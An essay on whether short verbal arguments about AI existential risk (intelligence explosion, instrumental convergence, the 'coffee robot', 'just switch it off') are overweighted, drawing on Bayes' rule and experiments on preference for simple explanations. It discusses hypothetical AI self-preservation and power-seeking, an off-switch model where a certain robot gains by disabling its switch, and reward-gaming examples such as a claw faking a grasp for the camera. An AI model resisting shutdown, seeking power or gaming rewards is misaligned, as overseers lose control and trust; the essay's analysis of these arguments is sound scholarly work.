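# Why short verbal arguments carry so much weight in reasoning about AI risk

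## The short arguments and what it would mean to overweight them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that very capable AI systems will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to control its own future. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. People who discuss the risk rely heavily on arguments instead, and some of the most influential fit into a sentence or two. One is that a machine that can improve itself will do so at a runaway pace, and another is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power. People who dismiss the risk also use short arguments, such as the claim that someone can always turn the machine off.

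A short verbal argument takes a few ordinary sentences, is easy to repeat, and leaves most of its premises unstated. The question is whether people give such arguments too much weight compared with evidence about how AI systems work. The original wordings are a good place to start because they are often more careful than the versions people repeat.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines". The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention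 that man need ever make". This process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. The intelligence explosion is the accelerating growth in capability that this loop would supposedly cause.

Good had been considering the idea for some years. In Good's 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a machine that is good enough starts designing a better one, at which point an explosion "will clearly occur". Good uses "clearly" in 1959 and "unquestionably" in 1965 at the same step in the argument, where a premise is missing.

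In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave a short argument for superintelligence. If people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, and every machine can build a successor that improves on it by at least the same ratio, then superintelligence follows by mathematical induction. The argument assumes what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers noted that the thesis could fail through diminishing returns. A 10% gain in intelligence might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

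If every generation improves on the last by 10%, capability reaches a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the one before, capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Each machine designs a better one in both cases, so Good's description fits both, though only the first is an explosion. The outcome depends on how fast the returns to research shrink, and growth models can be used to calculate the rate of decline that would prevent an explosion.

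Chalmers thought the thesis had some plausibility because small differences in design ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. He gave the example of Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024) countered in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that good ideas have become harder to find in some fields. For example, American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one per billion in the 2000s. These considerations don't settle the matter because neither is about AI research itself.

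Good also assumed, without saying so, that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared between people and machines. He moved from what the machine *could* design to what *would* happen, which assumes that somebody uses it to design better machines and that nobody stops it. Chalmers called disasters, disinclination and deliberate prevention "defeaters" and considered them a more serious obstacle than diminishing returns. The word "explosion" also implies rapid growth, but Good gave no argument for that speed in that passage. Thorstad observes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

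The passage has become even shorter as people have repeated it. Good's sentence about the last invention ended with a proviso, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept the proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but Chalmers's quotation stops just before it, as does the collection of Good's sayings at organism.earth. That collection does include the opening line of Good's paper, where Good writes that the survival of humanity *depends on* the early construction of such a machine, though many readers know the paper as a warning. An article at Gizmodo called the passage "a simple and elegant proof". It is simple and elegant, but it is not a proof without the proportionality thesis. Even specialists have tended to focus on other things. When Chalmers (2012) replied to 26 contributions to a symposium on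 *The Singularity*, he expressed mild disappointment that none of them had concentrated on that thesis, though he had named it as the most promising place to attack.

### Omohundro, Bostrom and the coffee robot

The first example used in the argument about power was a chess-playing robot. Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, proposed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves, protecting their goals from change and acquiring resources. Omohundro explained the reasoning in a conference talk from March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot can't play chess once it has been switched off, so a robot whose goal is to play chess will try to prevent that. For similar reasons, it will copy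 itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for whom it hurts.

That reasoning draws heavily on economics, particularly the expected utility theorem. Under this theorem, an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it assigned each outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the action with the highest average utility. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing. For example, a traveller who preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to move in a circle. Omohundro inferred that a self-improving system would remove such flaws from itself and end up close to the economist's rational agent. This inference applies only to a system that already examines and rewrites itself to pursue a goal. Omohundro also allowed for a few unusual cases in which a system would want to change its own goal.

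Omohundro (2016) dropped nearly all of this in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, arguing that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, "then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding the logic and explaining it to friends, and was puzzled that clever adults fought it. The nephew was right about the logic, but the argument is conditional on having such a goal, and how easily a child follows it has no bearing on whether the machines that people build have goals of that kind. The wording also changed, from the talk's claim that the robot *will* act to prevent its shutdown to the claim that an agent with that goal *should* try to.

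In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its standard form. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only as a means. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that attaining certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, "implying that" these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". They include survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make a machine kind.

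The paper is full of qualifications. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. One that lacks cheap technology, or that arrives late among equally powerful rivals, may gain nothing by grabbing resources. Bostrom was uneasy even about Omohundro's word "drive", which is short and evocative but suggests an urge like hunger. Filing a tax return serves many people's goals, but nobody has a drive to do it.

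Bostrom's sentence is weakest at the phrase "implying that". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the sentence into the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals and the claim that agents will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the law. An agent with several goals may reject a means that serves one of them because it would undermine the others. The argument for catastrophe also requires agents to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. People who work for a salary pursue some power, but hardly any of them attempt this.

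Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis and finds "at least an element of truth" in it. But Tarsney, too, lists premises the thesis needs before it implies a catastrophe. One is that developers would find it hard to be sure, before releasing an agent, that they had trained out its tendency to pursue power. Another is that a superhuman agent that valued power would be catastrophically dangerous, either because it would succeed in taking power or because its final goals or its best means of gaining power would be ruinous.

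Most people have heard the coffee example but none of this detail. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* in 2016 that a robot with the sole directive of fetching coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. In a talk the next year, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) told the audience that if they remembered one thing, it should be that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The audience laughed when he advised them to repeat it three times a day. The slogan is indisputably true, but the inference from it to a disabled off switch is open to dispute. The slogan also omits the article's condition that fetching coffee is the robot's sole directive.

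### How present systems come to behave as they do

Neither argument describes how a machine works. Omohundro said explicitly that it made no difference whether a system consisted of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. An argument that general could cover machines nobody has built yet, but because it is so general, checking it against a real machine takes some knowledge of how people make one.

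A language model is a program that reads text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It uses a neural network, which puts the text through a chain of simple calculations involving a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers automatically. Developers first train the model to predict huge amounts of text. They then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or an action, a rule called the reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The rewards are often based on the judgements of people who compare answers. The trained system's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it makes plans and carries them out.

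Alignment, in Tarsney's phrasing, is the problem of making sure that AI agents want what people want them to want. It is hard partly because a reward function captures its designers' wishes imperfectly. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe a simulated claw that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball using rewards from human observers. The policy instead learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it looked like it was grasping the ball. Another policy, trained to open boxes when keys were scarce, kept collecting keys even when they were plentiful and most of them were useless.

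Findings like these are mechanistic evidence, which is evidence about how a system produces its behaviour. It can come from experiments, measurements or inspection of the system's workings. These findings bear on a premise that Omohundro and Bostrom took for granted, that an AI system has a goal and plans toward it. Nobody codes a final goal into a language model. Training on rewards shapes the model's behaviour, and whether the trained model plans toward anything like a goal remains to be established. Ngo and colleagues said it was an important open question how far existing systems of this type plan toward internal goals. They also defended informal reasoning about dangers that nobody has yet cleanly observed, because neural networks are close to black boxes and new abilities can appear with little warning. Complete mechanistic evidence could therefore come too late.

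### Writing the premises down

Researchers can also test a verbal argument by formalizing it, which means restating it as a mathematical model with every assumption written out. Chalmers described the benefit when he turned Good's paragraph into premises: readers can see exactly what an opponent would have to deny.

Russell's coffee line went through this treatment almost at once, partly at his own hands. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagined a robot that is considering an action and wants whatever is best for a human. The robot may act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it proceed or presses the switch. Call the value of the action to the human *U*, and let π(*U*) be the probability that the human lets it go ahead. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is then

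Δ = E[π(*U*)·*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0},

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs about *U*. The first term is what waiting is worth, and the second is the better of acting at once and switching itself off.

In an invented example, the robot believes there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a human who always chooses correctly is worth 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The incentive to leave the switch alone is the difference, 4. If the robot is instead certain that the action is worth +10, and the human presses the switch by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. The incentive is then −1, so the robot does better by disabling the switch.

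So the slogan holds for a machine that is certain of its objective and faces a fallible human, but not for one that is unsure what the human wants and has good reason to trust the human's choice. This was Russell's point, and his answer in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (2017) is that designers should not give the robot a fixed objective. A later reworking, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), focuses on the same two quantities, the robot's certainty and the human's rationality. Researchers can't use the mathematics to determine which kind of machine a given laboratory has trained, but they can use it to decide what to look for.

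### Overweighting, in numbers

To overweight an argument is to change one's confidence by more than the argument's real power to separate true conclusions from false ones allows. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It works most simply with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

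and the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Good, as it happens, helped to develop this very measure under the name of the Bayes factor, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good*.

Suppose a reader gives some claim about AI a probability of 10% and then meets a persuasive short argument for it. The evidence here is the fact that somebody has found such an argument. Its strength depends on how much more often people would find one if the claim were true than if it were false. Say they would find one 90% of the time if the claim were true. Clever people with an interest in a question are good at producing arguments, so say they would find an equally persuasive one 45% of the time if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 45, or 2. The odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, and the probability rises to about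 18%.

Out of a thousand such claims, a hundred would be true. Ninety of the true claims would come with a persuasive argument, and so would 405 of the 900 false ones. So of the 495 claims with a persuasive argument, 90, or about 18%, would be true.

A second reader starts from the same 10% but treats the argument as if its likelihood ratio were 10. The odds become 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%. This reader now thinks the claim is more likely true than not, when the argument should have left it unlikely. The reader overestimated how rarely people find arguments this good for false claims, an error that is possible even if the argument contains no mistake.

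Repetition can have the same effect. Someone who hears the argument from three people and counts it as three independent pieces of evidence doubles the odds three times and arrives at 47%. Ignoring the argument and staying at 10% is the opposite error. The same formula applies to mechanistic evidence, even when it comes from a laboratory. An experiment that would have turned out the same way whether or not the claim was true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate.

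### The same test for dismissals

Bayes' rule applies equally to arguments on either side, and the literature against AI risk has its own slogans, comparable to the coffee robot. Omohundro collected several from audiences at his lectures, who objected that the argument was "anthropomorphizing", that it "only applies to evolved systems", or that economics did not describe intelligence. In an article for Scientific American, Russell records the suggestion that people could just "switch them off", and replies that this treats a superintelligent machine as too stupid to think of the possibility. *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), a commentary from the Boston broadcaster GBH, declared the singularity science fiction because nobody had yet made a system "even a little bit intelligent". That claim was debatable in 2015, and it needed a further premise about the pace of progress to be a reason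 to expect nothing later. By 2022, Ngo and colleagues could cite human-level play at the strategy games StarCraft 2 and Diplomacy.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) responds directly to the chess robot argument. It argues that a chess program searches only among the possibilities its designers defined, and that its goal has no meaning outside that space. The idea that more computing power would lead it to resist shutdown is therefore "impossible by definition". This is a strong reply for an ordinary chess program, and it depends on a limit that Omohundro's version doesn't address. But it assumes, without saying so, that the systems worth worrying about will be confined in the same way. An agent that works through a computer's files and the open internet is not, and the essay later raises the case of algorithms with a wider search space.

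Thorstad uses the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" against the intelligence explosion. The slogan follows from Bayes' rule, since a claim that starts with a very low probability needs a very large likelihood ratio to become credible. But the slogan does not show that the starting probability is low, so it gives a reader who already found the claim fairly plausible no reason to doubt it.

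Readers can overweight dismissals just as much. If a quip against the risk has a likelihood ratio of one half, it should lower a reader's estimate of the risk from 10% to about 5%. A reader who treats the ratio as one tenth ends at about 1%, and may stop thinking about the subject.

This arithmetic doesn't show which conclusions are true. The reader at 53% has reasoned badly, but the claim may still be true, as it is about 18% of the time in the example. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Anyone who accepted that date because of his paragraph gave the paragraph too much weight, but Good's error about the date doesn't settle whether machines that design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion.

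## Why a simple explanation can seem likelier than it is

Good traced a very large outcome to a machine that can design machines, and Omohundro traced one to an agent with a goal. Psychologists have found that people often favour explanations like these, in which a single cause has several effects. This preference is usually sensible, because an explanation that requires one event is often more probable than one that requires two. It leads to mistakes when people keep to it even though the numbers show that an explanation with more causes is more probable. Experimenters can measure this by inventing a problem and supplying the numbers themselves.

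### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked university students to act as doctors on a planet called Zorg. An alien named Treda has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes the soreness but never the spots, and a Humel infection always causes the spots but never the soreness. Nothing else causes either symptom. The students chose the "most satisfying" explanation from a list. Because the diseases were invented, the students couldn't rely on knowledge of real illnesses.

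In the first experiment the students learned nothing about how common the diseases were, and 96% chose the single disease. That answer is defensible, because if all three diseases are about equally rare, an alien is more likely to have one of them than a particular two. Of the students who chose the single disease, 39% gave a reason of this kind. A separate group chose between a common disease and a rarer one, each of which caused both symptoms, and 92% picked the common one. So the students did consider probability when the explanations were equally simple.

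The second experiment set simplicity against probability. The 144 students learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Tritchet's syndrome, the single-disease explanation, always affected 50 aliens, while the numbers for the other two diseases varied. In one version, those two diseases affected 268 and 280 aliens. If they occur independently, about 100 aliens have both, which makes the pair twice as common as the single disease. Even so, 67% of the students chose the single disease. In the most extreme version, the pair was ten times as common, and 39% still chose the single disease.

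The students did not all switch at the same ratio. Lombrozo fitted a statistical model to the choices across all eight versions and found that the students, as a group, behaved as if they initially thought the simple explanation was about four times as probable as the complex one (the data were compatible with any factor from 2.3 to 6). They then gave the disease counts roughly the correct weight. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, multiplying a starting preference of 4 to 1 by counts of 1 to 2 gives 2 to 1, or 67%, which is the share who chose the single disease in that version. At 1 to 10, the rule gives 29%, somewhat below the 39% who chose it.

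The factor of four describes the students as a group. It could also come from a mixture of students who used the numbers they were given and students who ignored them, even if no individual student believed that simple explanations are four times as probable. Most of the students could do the arithmetic, since 69% of them solved a problem on another page that required the same multiplication of probabilities. Whether they solved it had no significant connection with the explanation they chose.

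People who chose the simple explanation also tended to misremember the evidence. In the third experiment, 108 students watched slides of individual aliens testing positive or negative, instead of reading totals. They then explained an alien's two symptoms and estimated how common each disease was. The single disease that caused both symptoms affected about 7% of the aliens. When the pair of diseases that offered the alternative explanation was twice as common, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, against 8% among those who had chosen the pair. When the pair was ten times as common, the estimates were 29% and 10%. The second difference alone could be due to chance, but the two together are hard to dismiss. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo later varied whether people explained or estimated first, to separate cause from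 effect. They concluded that committing to a simple but unlikely explanation distorts memory of the evidence.

The fourth experiment used a version in which the single disease affected 50 aliens and the pair about 73. When students saw only the separate disease counts, 61% had chosen the single disease. Lombrozo added a sentence stating how many aliens had each pair of diseases, and the share fell to 17%. Another group didn't see that sentence but was asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one. In that group, 46% chose the single disease, which was not significantly different from 61%. Asking about likelihood was therefore not enough to make students choose the more probable explanation, but telling them how many aliens had both diseases mostly was. The students seem to have used simplicity in place of a probability they hadn't worked out.

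A long chain of consequences can seem simple if it all starts from one cause. Suppose a patient is tired and losing weight. Insomnia and a poor appetite could have arisen separately, or depression could have caused both. The depression account has three causes rather than two, but it leaves only one unexplained. In four experiments with invented diseases, Pacer and Lombrozo found that people's preferences followed the number of unexplained causes, not the total number. The preference was greater when the first cause was strongly linked to its effects.

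### The causes that an explanation rules out

A possible reason for the mistake is that people attend to the causes an explanation includes and neglect those it excludes. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, tested this idea in three studies with 982 people in total. One of their problems concerns an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs always cause both faults. Worn gears always cause slow running, and a winding malfunction always causes skipped hours. People compared two explanations, which stated what was absent as well as what was present:

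- misplaced spring-plugs, but not worn gears or a winding malfunction;
- worn gears and a winding malfunction, but not misplaced spring-plugs.

Suppose each defect occurs in 20% of clocks, independently of the others. The chance that a clock has misplaced spring-plugs and neither other defect is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8%. The chance that it has only the other two defects is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%. Both explanations fully account for the clock's behaviour, so the simple one remains four times as probable.

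Now suppose that each defect occurs in 80% of clocks. The two probabilities swap, so the complex explanation becomes four times as probable as the simple one. When defects are common, a clock that lacks two of them is unusual. Someone who considers only the defects that are present will miss this, because having one defect is always at least as probable as having two that are equally common.

| How common each defect is | What the person considers | One defect | Two defects | Odds |
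|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Present and absent defects | 12.8% | 3.2% | 4 to 1 for the simple explanation |
| 20% | Present defects only | 20% | 4% | 5 to 1 for the simple explanation |
| 80% | Present and absent defects | 3.2% | 12.8% | 4 to 1 for the complex explanation |
| 80% | Present defects only | 80% | 64% | 5 to 4 for the simple explanation |

People who take the absences into account should therefore change which explanation they favour as the defects go from rare to common. In the first study, which had 291 participants, some people judged how likely each explanation was given the symptoms. Among those whose answers the researchers could classify, only 14% switched, while 43% favoured the simple explanation at both rates.

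Other habits could produce the same result. For example, people might assume that defects are rare regardless of what they are told. The next two studies therefore made the absences harder to overlook. In one version of the second study, the clue was that both mineral oil and synthetic oil were missing from a factory's storeroom. One machine used both kinds and two others used one kind each, so an extra refill would have left the clue unchanged. In the other version, exactly four ounces of oil were missing, so any extra refill would have changed the total. The share of people who favoured the simple explanation at both rates fell from 63% in the first version to 52% in the second, and the share who switched correctly rose from 16% to 34%.

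The third study replaced the absence with something that had its own effect. The machines were in a high-power or low-power mode, rather than on or off, and each mode used a stated amount of electricity. In this version 55% of people switched, compared with 49% when the machines were on or off. On average, people now leaned towards the complex explanation when the high-power mode was common about as strongly as towards the simple one when it was rare.

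These results support the proposed mechanism, but some of the differences between versions in the third study were too small to rule out chance, and the researchers had not planned in advance to classify individual people. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo also allow that people may like simple explanations partly because they are easier to think about.

Ignoring absences is usually reasonable. If Alice fetches a glass of water, she is probably thirsty. Nobody could list every other reason she might have for fetching it, such as watering a plant or putting out a fire, and check that each was absent. Leaving out the alternatives gives the right answer with much less effort when they are rare, but it fails when they are common.

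People may also like simple explanations for the same reason they like efficient methods, which has less to do with probability. In seven experiments summarized in Neuroscience News's *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, Ori Friedman and colleagues told 2,820 people about simple and complex ways of producing an outcome. Some people judged which was more appealing as an explanation of the outcome, and others judged which was more appealing as a way of bringing it about. The two groups had similar preferences. On this account, a reader could find Good's paragraph satisfying without thinking an intelligence explosion any more probable. But the students in the Zorg experiment who chose the unlikely simple explanation also overestimated how common its cause was, so the preference sometimes extends to beliefs about probability.

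### When people prefer the complicated answer

The evidence is less uniform outside studies set in invented clinics. Zemla, Sloman, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2017), in *Evaluating everyday explanations*, collected explanations from sources that included "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain answers to hard questions. According to a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *People's preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017), the researchers expected readers to rate the simpler explanations higher, but readers preferred the complex ones. In a follow-up described in the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, the researchers gave people one causal mechanism, a different one, or both together, and people preferred both.

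One reason may be that people have learned from experience to expect several causes behind everyday events. *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, the Psychonomic Society's commentary on the study, suggests this and gives the example of plants, which thrive because of good soil, enough sun and enough water. The task also differed from the one on Zorg, where students chose between one cause and two different causes. Zemla and colleagues instead added a second mechanism to the first. It can't be more probable that both mechanisms operated than that one of them did, so liking the longer explanation can also lead to error if people treat it as the more probable one.

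*Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) proposes a way to reconcile some of these results: people use simplicity to judge how probable an explanation is before seeing the evidence, and complexity to judge how well it fits the evidence. In the first study, people read about elves with feverish muffets and wrinkled ears, and answered on a scale from −5 for the simple explanation (one disease) to +5 for the complex one (two diseases). When asked whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one disease or a particular two, they leaned towards one, averaging −2.19. When asked which elf was more likely to develop both symptoms, they leaned towards the elf with two diseases, averaging +1.41.

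The second judgement should matter more when causes are unreliable, and it apparently did. People strongly favoured the single disease when diseases always produced their symptoms, with an average of −3.81. The preference weakened to between −3.00 and −2.48 when diseases produced their symptoms only some of the time, although Johnson and colleagues had chosen the numbers so that both explanations still fitted the evidence about equally well. People also favoured single causes more for physical systems, such as ultraviolet waves, than for social ones, such as a volleyball team. For reliable causes, the averages were −2.76 for physical systems and −1.81 for social ones. The preference for simplicity was weaker for social and unpredictable systems, but it did not reverse in any of these overall judgements.

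Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose a different reconciliation, that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. In four studies, people read scenarios and then predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be, wrote an explanation, or rated explanations they were given. They tended to want simple explanations for simple events and complex explanations for complex ones. If this is right, the appeal of a one-sentence argument depends partly on whether its audience already thinks the subject is simple.

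### Explaining an outcome makes it more believable

Explaining why something might be true can also make it seem likelier, whether or not the explanation is simple. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people had to explain why a possibility might be true, or imagine a scenario in which it was, and afterwards expressed more confidence that it was true. Much of this work concerned future events. In experiments that Hirt and a co-author describe, people who explained how a hypothetical event might come about then judged it more likely than people who had not.

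Becoming more confident can be reasonable, since someone who had thought an outcome impossible learns something by discovering a plausible route to it. But in these experiments the researcher chooses which outcome people explain, and that choice is not evidence about which outcome will happen. If one group explains why a team will win its next match and another explains why it will lose, the two groups cannot both be right to become more confident.

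Koehler proposes that people explain why something might be true by temporarily assuming that it is, then asking how well it would account for the evidence. The assumption affects how they picture the problem, how they judge the evidence and what information they look for, all at the expense of the alternatives. A person explaining why a team will win, for example, looks for its strengths and may then read a recent narrow victory as a sign of resilience. Some of these effects last after the exercise is over. It follows that any task in which people treat a claim as true should raise their confidence in it, even if nobody asks them to explain it.

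Explaining something may also strengthen the preference for simple explanations. Walker, Bonawitz and Lombrozo showed young children some sick plants and asked some of the children why the plants were sick. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*, five-year-olds who had to explain more strongly preferred a simple cause than those who did not. The effect did not appear in four-year-olds or six-year-olds, so it is weak evidence about adults. There is much more evidence for the general link between explanation and confidence, and Tešić and Hahn describe that research as consistent.

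Readers of arguments about AI usually have to do this exercise. To follow Good's paragraph, a reader has to suppose that an ultraintelligent machine exists and then work out what it would do. Researchers who spend years describing how AI could cause a catastrophe repeat the exercise many times, as do commentators who spend years describing why it will be an ordinary technology. Koehler's account gives a reason to expect both groups to become more confident than their evidence warrants.

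### Feeling that one understands

People are also poor judges of how much they understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this problem in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science: An Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, flush toilets and locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, the same people rated their understanding lower. Most had mistaken a rough idea of what a device did for knowledge of how its parts worked. The drop was much smaller or absent for other kinds of knowledge, such as capital cities and film plots, where people can more easily tell whether they know the answer.

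Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman applied the method to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). They asked Americans to explain, step by step, how policies such as a flat tax or a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would produce their effects. People then rated their understanding lower, and their opinions of the policies became more moderate. Listing reasons for their opinions did not have the same moderating effect. The finding suggested that an easy way to reduce overconfidence is to ask people how something works instead of why they believe in it.

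The remedy has not held up well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) attempted three close, preregistered replications in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. People again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a policy, but their opinions did not become more moderate. The evidence that people overrate their understanding is therefore much stronger than the evidence that correcting the overestimate changes their opinions. Someone who tries to write out, stage by stage, how a machine would improve itself may well find gaps but may remain just as sure of the conclusion.

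In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen proposes a reason why the gaps often stay hidden. Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need some signal that they have thought enough, and Nguyen suggests that the feeling of clarity is one such signal. People keep investigating while they are confused, and feel they can safely move on once things seem clear. The feeling often accompanies real understanding but can occur without it. When it does, people stop before they reach the flaws, and because they have stopped, they are unlikely to discover their mistake.

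Nguyen attributes the feeling to experiences that come with understanding something. Scattered facts fall into place, and people can then sort new cases quickly, explain them easily and pass the explanation on. A belief system can provide all of these experiences without being accurate, and somebody who doesn't care about accuracy can design one to do so. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which give a ready explanation for every event, and numerical rankings, such as those that reduce a country's quality of life to a single score. A ranking can produce the feeling even if its creators had good administrative reasons for it and didn't mean to mislead anyone.

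Some experimental findings fit the argument. People are readier to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in an easy-to-read font. Relying on this ease works well where most statements are true, and people can revise the habit if they notice it misleading them. A mistake in a theory of bridge-building is easy to notice because bridges fall down, but errors about morality, or about complicated social and scientific questions that a layperson can't check, may never become so obvious. Nguyen presents this account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work, and it should get less weight than the experiments on simplicity.

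Omohundro's nephew easily explained the chess robot to his friends, but if the hypothesis is right, that ease is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Being able to explain an idea to others is one of the experiences Nguyen lists, and false ideas can provide it too. With a future catastrophe, there is also no event like the falling bridge to expose a bad argument in time. But clarity isn't evidence against an argument either. Good explanations are often clear, so a reader who distrusted every clear argument about AI would reject many sound ones.

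### From alien diseases to AI

None of these experiments used arguments about AI risk, so applying their results to those arguments is an inference. The students in the Zorg experiment were explaining symptoms that an alien already had, while Good and Omohundro were predicting what machines would do. Most of the participants were students or people recruited online, and specialists who know the subject may reason differently. Lombrozo describes an earlier study by David Lagnado in which most of 20 graduate students in computer science chose explanations by probability rather than simplicity. But Lagnado gave them an advantage by telling them how probable each explanation was and showing them the same problem several times with different numbers.

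Of these findings, the neglect of absent causes seems the most likely to apply here. The claim "self-improvement leads to explosion" includes one cause but omits the condition that all bottlenecks are absent or too weak to stop the process from accelerating. Possible bottlenecks include a shortage of computer chips, experiments that take a long time to run, and the diminishing returns that Chalmers considered.

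As with the clock, how much this omission matters depends on how common bottlenecks are. Suppose there are three possible bottlenecks, independent of one another and each strong enough to prevent an explosion. If each has a 20% chance of being present, the chance that all three are absent is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If each has an 80% chance, the chance that all three are absent falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%. A person who thinks only about the self-improving machine would give the same answer in both cases. These figures are invented, and real bottlenecks would not be independent, since an AI system capable enough to get round one might get round the others. The example shows only that a reader can't judge the sentence without some idea of what it leaves out.

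The argument about power has the same structure. Bostrom derived five instrumental goals from the single assumption that an agent has a final goal. An explanation with one unexplained cause and five consequences is the kind that people preferred in Pacer and Lombrozo's experiments. But the short version leaves out a second assumption, that nothing would make the agent reject those means. Thorstad, for example, has other values that would keep him from robbing a bank. The omission matters little if such values are rare in trained systems, but if they are common, the argument is much weaker than it seems.

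Dismissals are open to the same criticism. "Someone can always turn the machine off" includes one cause of safety but leaves out what would have to be absent for it to work. For instance, there must be no copies running elsewhere, and no business or hospital that depends on the system so much that its owners hesitate to turn it off. Somebody also has to notice the danger in time. A reader who finds the sentence reassuring may be making the same mistake people made about the clock.

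If a one-cause account of the future of AI and a more complicated account were equally probable, someone with the 4 to 1 preference of Lombrozo's students would give the simple account a probability of 80%. We have no good reason to expect that figure to hold for AI. Johnson and colleagues found a weaker preference for simplicity when causes were unreliable and when the system was social, and AI development is very uncertain and involves companies and governments. On the other hand, the word "explosion" makes AI development sound like a physical process, and Good's "unquestionably" makes the cause sound reliable. Both word choices might strengthen the preference, but this is a guess that none of these studies tested. The results on complex explanations also suggest that a long, detailed story about an AI takeover could gain undeserved credibility from its detail.

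The experiments also suggest how to reword a short argument. Students in the Zorg experiment mostly stopped favouring the simple explanation when they learned how common the pair of diseases was. Nobody can give such a figure for intelligence explosions. But people also reasoned better about the factory when "off" became "low-power mode", and sentences about AI can be reworded in the same way. "Self-improvement leads to explosion" becomes "AI speeds up AI research, while chips and experiments keep pace". The claim about the off switch becomes "someone will notice the danger in time and be willing to shut the system down despite the losses". These versions are less memorable than the originals, but the first gives readers a reason to look up how fast chip production is growing.

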